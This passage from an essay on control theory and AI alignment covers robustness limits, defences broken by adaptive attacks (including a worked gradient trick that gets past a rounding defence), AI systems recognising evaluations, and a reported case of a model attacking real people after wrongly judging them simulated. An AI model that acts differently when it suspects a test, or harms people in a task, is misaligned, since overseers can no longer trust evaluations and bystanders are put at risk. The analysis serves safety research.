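Researchers who work with pixel limits can reply that small changes are a minimal test. An attacker who may crop and refilm a video may also alter its pixels slightly, so a classifier that fails against the small change also fails against the larger set. This is correct, so failing the test is informative, but passing it is much weaker evidence because protection against one set of changes need not extend to another. For instance, language models trained against strings at the end of a text were not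 reliably protected when the string came first. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are reasons unrelated to security for studying small changes, but they object to promising security in a paper without describing a plausible attacker.

### Defences that failed within their own set

Many published defences also failed against the small changes they were meant to stop. Their designers had tested them with existing attacks, and other researchers then defeated them with attacks written for each defence.

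Suppose the drone's designers round every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before the picture reaches the linear classifier. A tiny change to one pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack has no direction to follow. The classifier would appear safe in a test with that attack. But an attacker can find a direction by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Moving every pixel by 0.02 in that direction pushes about a fifth of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those changes by 0.1. The average change is still 0.02 per pixel, so the attack still lowers the score by about 2 and flips the label.

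Detectors, which try to recognise altered images rather than label them correctly, had the same weakness. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to the order of moves. If the attacker commits to a method first, its images follow a fixed pattern that the defender can learn to recognise, but if the defender moves first, the attacker can search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many detectors this way, and other researchers have since done the same to further defences for images and chatbots.

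The controllers that Rohrs tested failed because the plant lay outside the set that the proofs covered. The machine-learning defences failed against changes within their assumed set, because their designers had checked only a few of those changes. A certificate rules out failures of the second kind, but attackers may still make changes that fall outside the certified radius.

### Future situations and growing ability

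Alignment researchers can't yet specify the full set of changes. It would have to include situations that nobody has thought of and the system's own growth in ability. Training against high regret partly addresses this by searching for bad situations automatically, but it can find only those that the simulator can produce. Penn ASSET's *Robust Machine Learning*, which describes a University of Pennsylvania project applying adversarial machine learning to AI safety, identifies formally defining the safety problems as the challenge.

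Growth in ability is especially hard to handle because it can invalidate earlier measurements. If the drone's engineers replace its route planner, they can't assume that the new planner will treat trampolines as the old one did. AI developers face the same problem with every new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A control engineer would call each new model a new plant and measure it again before trusting the old bounds.

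### Systems that recognise tests

Measuring again helps only if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

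*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes the ability to recognise a test from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not one suspects a test. Anthropic had examined its models' internal activity during automated audits and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

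Tests could be much weaker evidence of reliability if a system can recognise them. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, and the tests resemble real use, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. But if it recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 100 are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 3%. Even that assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use.

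A system can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

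Control has only a partial counterpart. Measuring a machine can change it, as when a sensor adds weight to a light wing, but an engineer can allow for the weight because the wing responds to forces in the same way whether or not it is being tested. A closer parallel is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The company had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and to run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments, which the software was not programmed to detect. People had written the deception into the controller, so investigators could look for the code. A trained network may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and it would contain no such line of code to find.

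### Importing control's method into alignment

Some researchers want alignment to adopt control theory's whole method, including its models and proofs. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular AI models, and that these observations are hard to generalise. Perrier proposes dividing an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society, and describing the control at each layer and how the layers affect one another.

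A toy model illustrates the idea with two layers, training and behaviour:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-u_t+\xi_t,\qquad y_t=c^\top w_t+v_t .$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of the network's weights, $u_t$ is the training update, $y_t$ is a safety score such as toxicity, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are noise. The list $c$ gives each weight's effect on the score, and Perrier assumes it is known. This is an LQG problem, so a standard formula gives the updates with the lowest expected cost.

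The assumption about $c$ removes most of the difficulty. Suppose a network has two weights and the score is their sum. The weights 3 and 2 give a score of 5, but so do 103 and −98, although a real network would behave very differently with the second pair. The difference between the weights can't be worked out from the score, so if noise affects each weight independently, uncertainty about the difference grows at every step and the constant filter required by Perrier's formula doesn't exist. Developers could avoid this problem by reading the weights directly from their files, but they would still lack $c$, because in a real network the effect of one weight depends on all the others and on the prompt.

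A robust version would treat the linear formula as a nominal model and bound its error. If $H$ limits how fast the slope of the score can change, the actual change in score after an update $u$ differs from the prediction by at most $\tfrac12H\|u\|^2$. Suppose $c$ has length 1, $H=100$, and the update is in the direction of $c$. An update of length 0.01 should change the score by 0.01, with an error of at most 0.005. For an update of length 0.1, the predicted change is 0.1 but the error can reach 0.5, so the score could even fall. Somebody would have to establish $H$ for every prompt that matters. Without such a bound, we know only that the toy controller is optimal for its own model, and Doyle's counterexample showed that an optimal controller may tolerate almost no error in its model.

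Perrier expects the objection that language models are too large and nonlinear for control theory, and replies that robust and stochastic control exist to handle uncertainty and that approximate models can still provide useful bounds. The reply is fair about size, since control engineers routinely simplify complicated machines, but they also measure the error this introduces. Perrier answers the objection from Goodhart's law similarly, by pointing to minimax methods that account for attempts to game the specification. Those methods need a set of possible reward errors, which raises the same problem of how to find the set.

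*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, tries to import the method more directly. It proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The specification defines the property to be preserved, and the world model determines the set of allowed changes.

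For the drone, the world model might contain the equations of flight, a map and a range of winds, and the specification might forbid flying over playgrounds. One way to use them is to allow a planned route only if the verifier can prove it is safe. An important advantage over testing is that this filter applies the same check to every route, whether or not the planner has detected a test. Like Donti and colleagues' safety layer, it also doesn't require anyone to analyse the network that proposes the routes.

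The proof applies only to the world model, which can differ from the real world. If the map omits a new playground, the verifier will approve a route over it. A stronger planner is more likely to find such a route. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict how people respond to what they read, and nobody has equations that do this with a known margin of error.

Supporters could reply that the world model can include a range of possibilities instead of a single prediction, as a robust controller's set of plants does. They could also restrict the method to areas with good models, such as flight paths or power grids, although this leaves out many of the uses that worry alignment researchers. Or they could aim for guarantees that hold with high probability, which Perrier suggests may be more practical for language models than absolute ones.

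The system can also compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simpler controller when the two differ. Whether this works depends on what the system monitors. In Rohrs's simulation with the constant disturbance, an engineer who watched only the output would have had little warning, but one who watched $K$ could have stepped in early. For a large neural network, researchers would first have to learn which internal quantities to watch.
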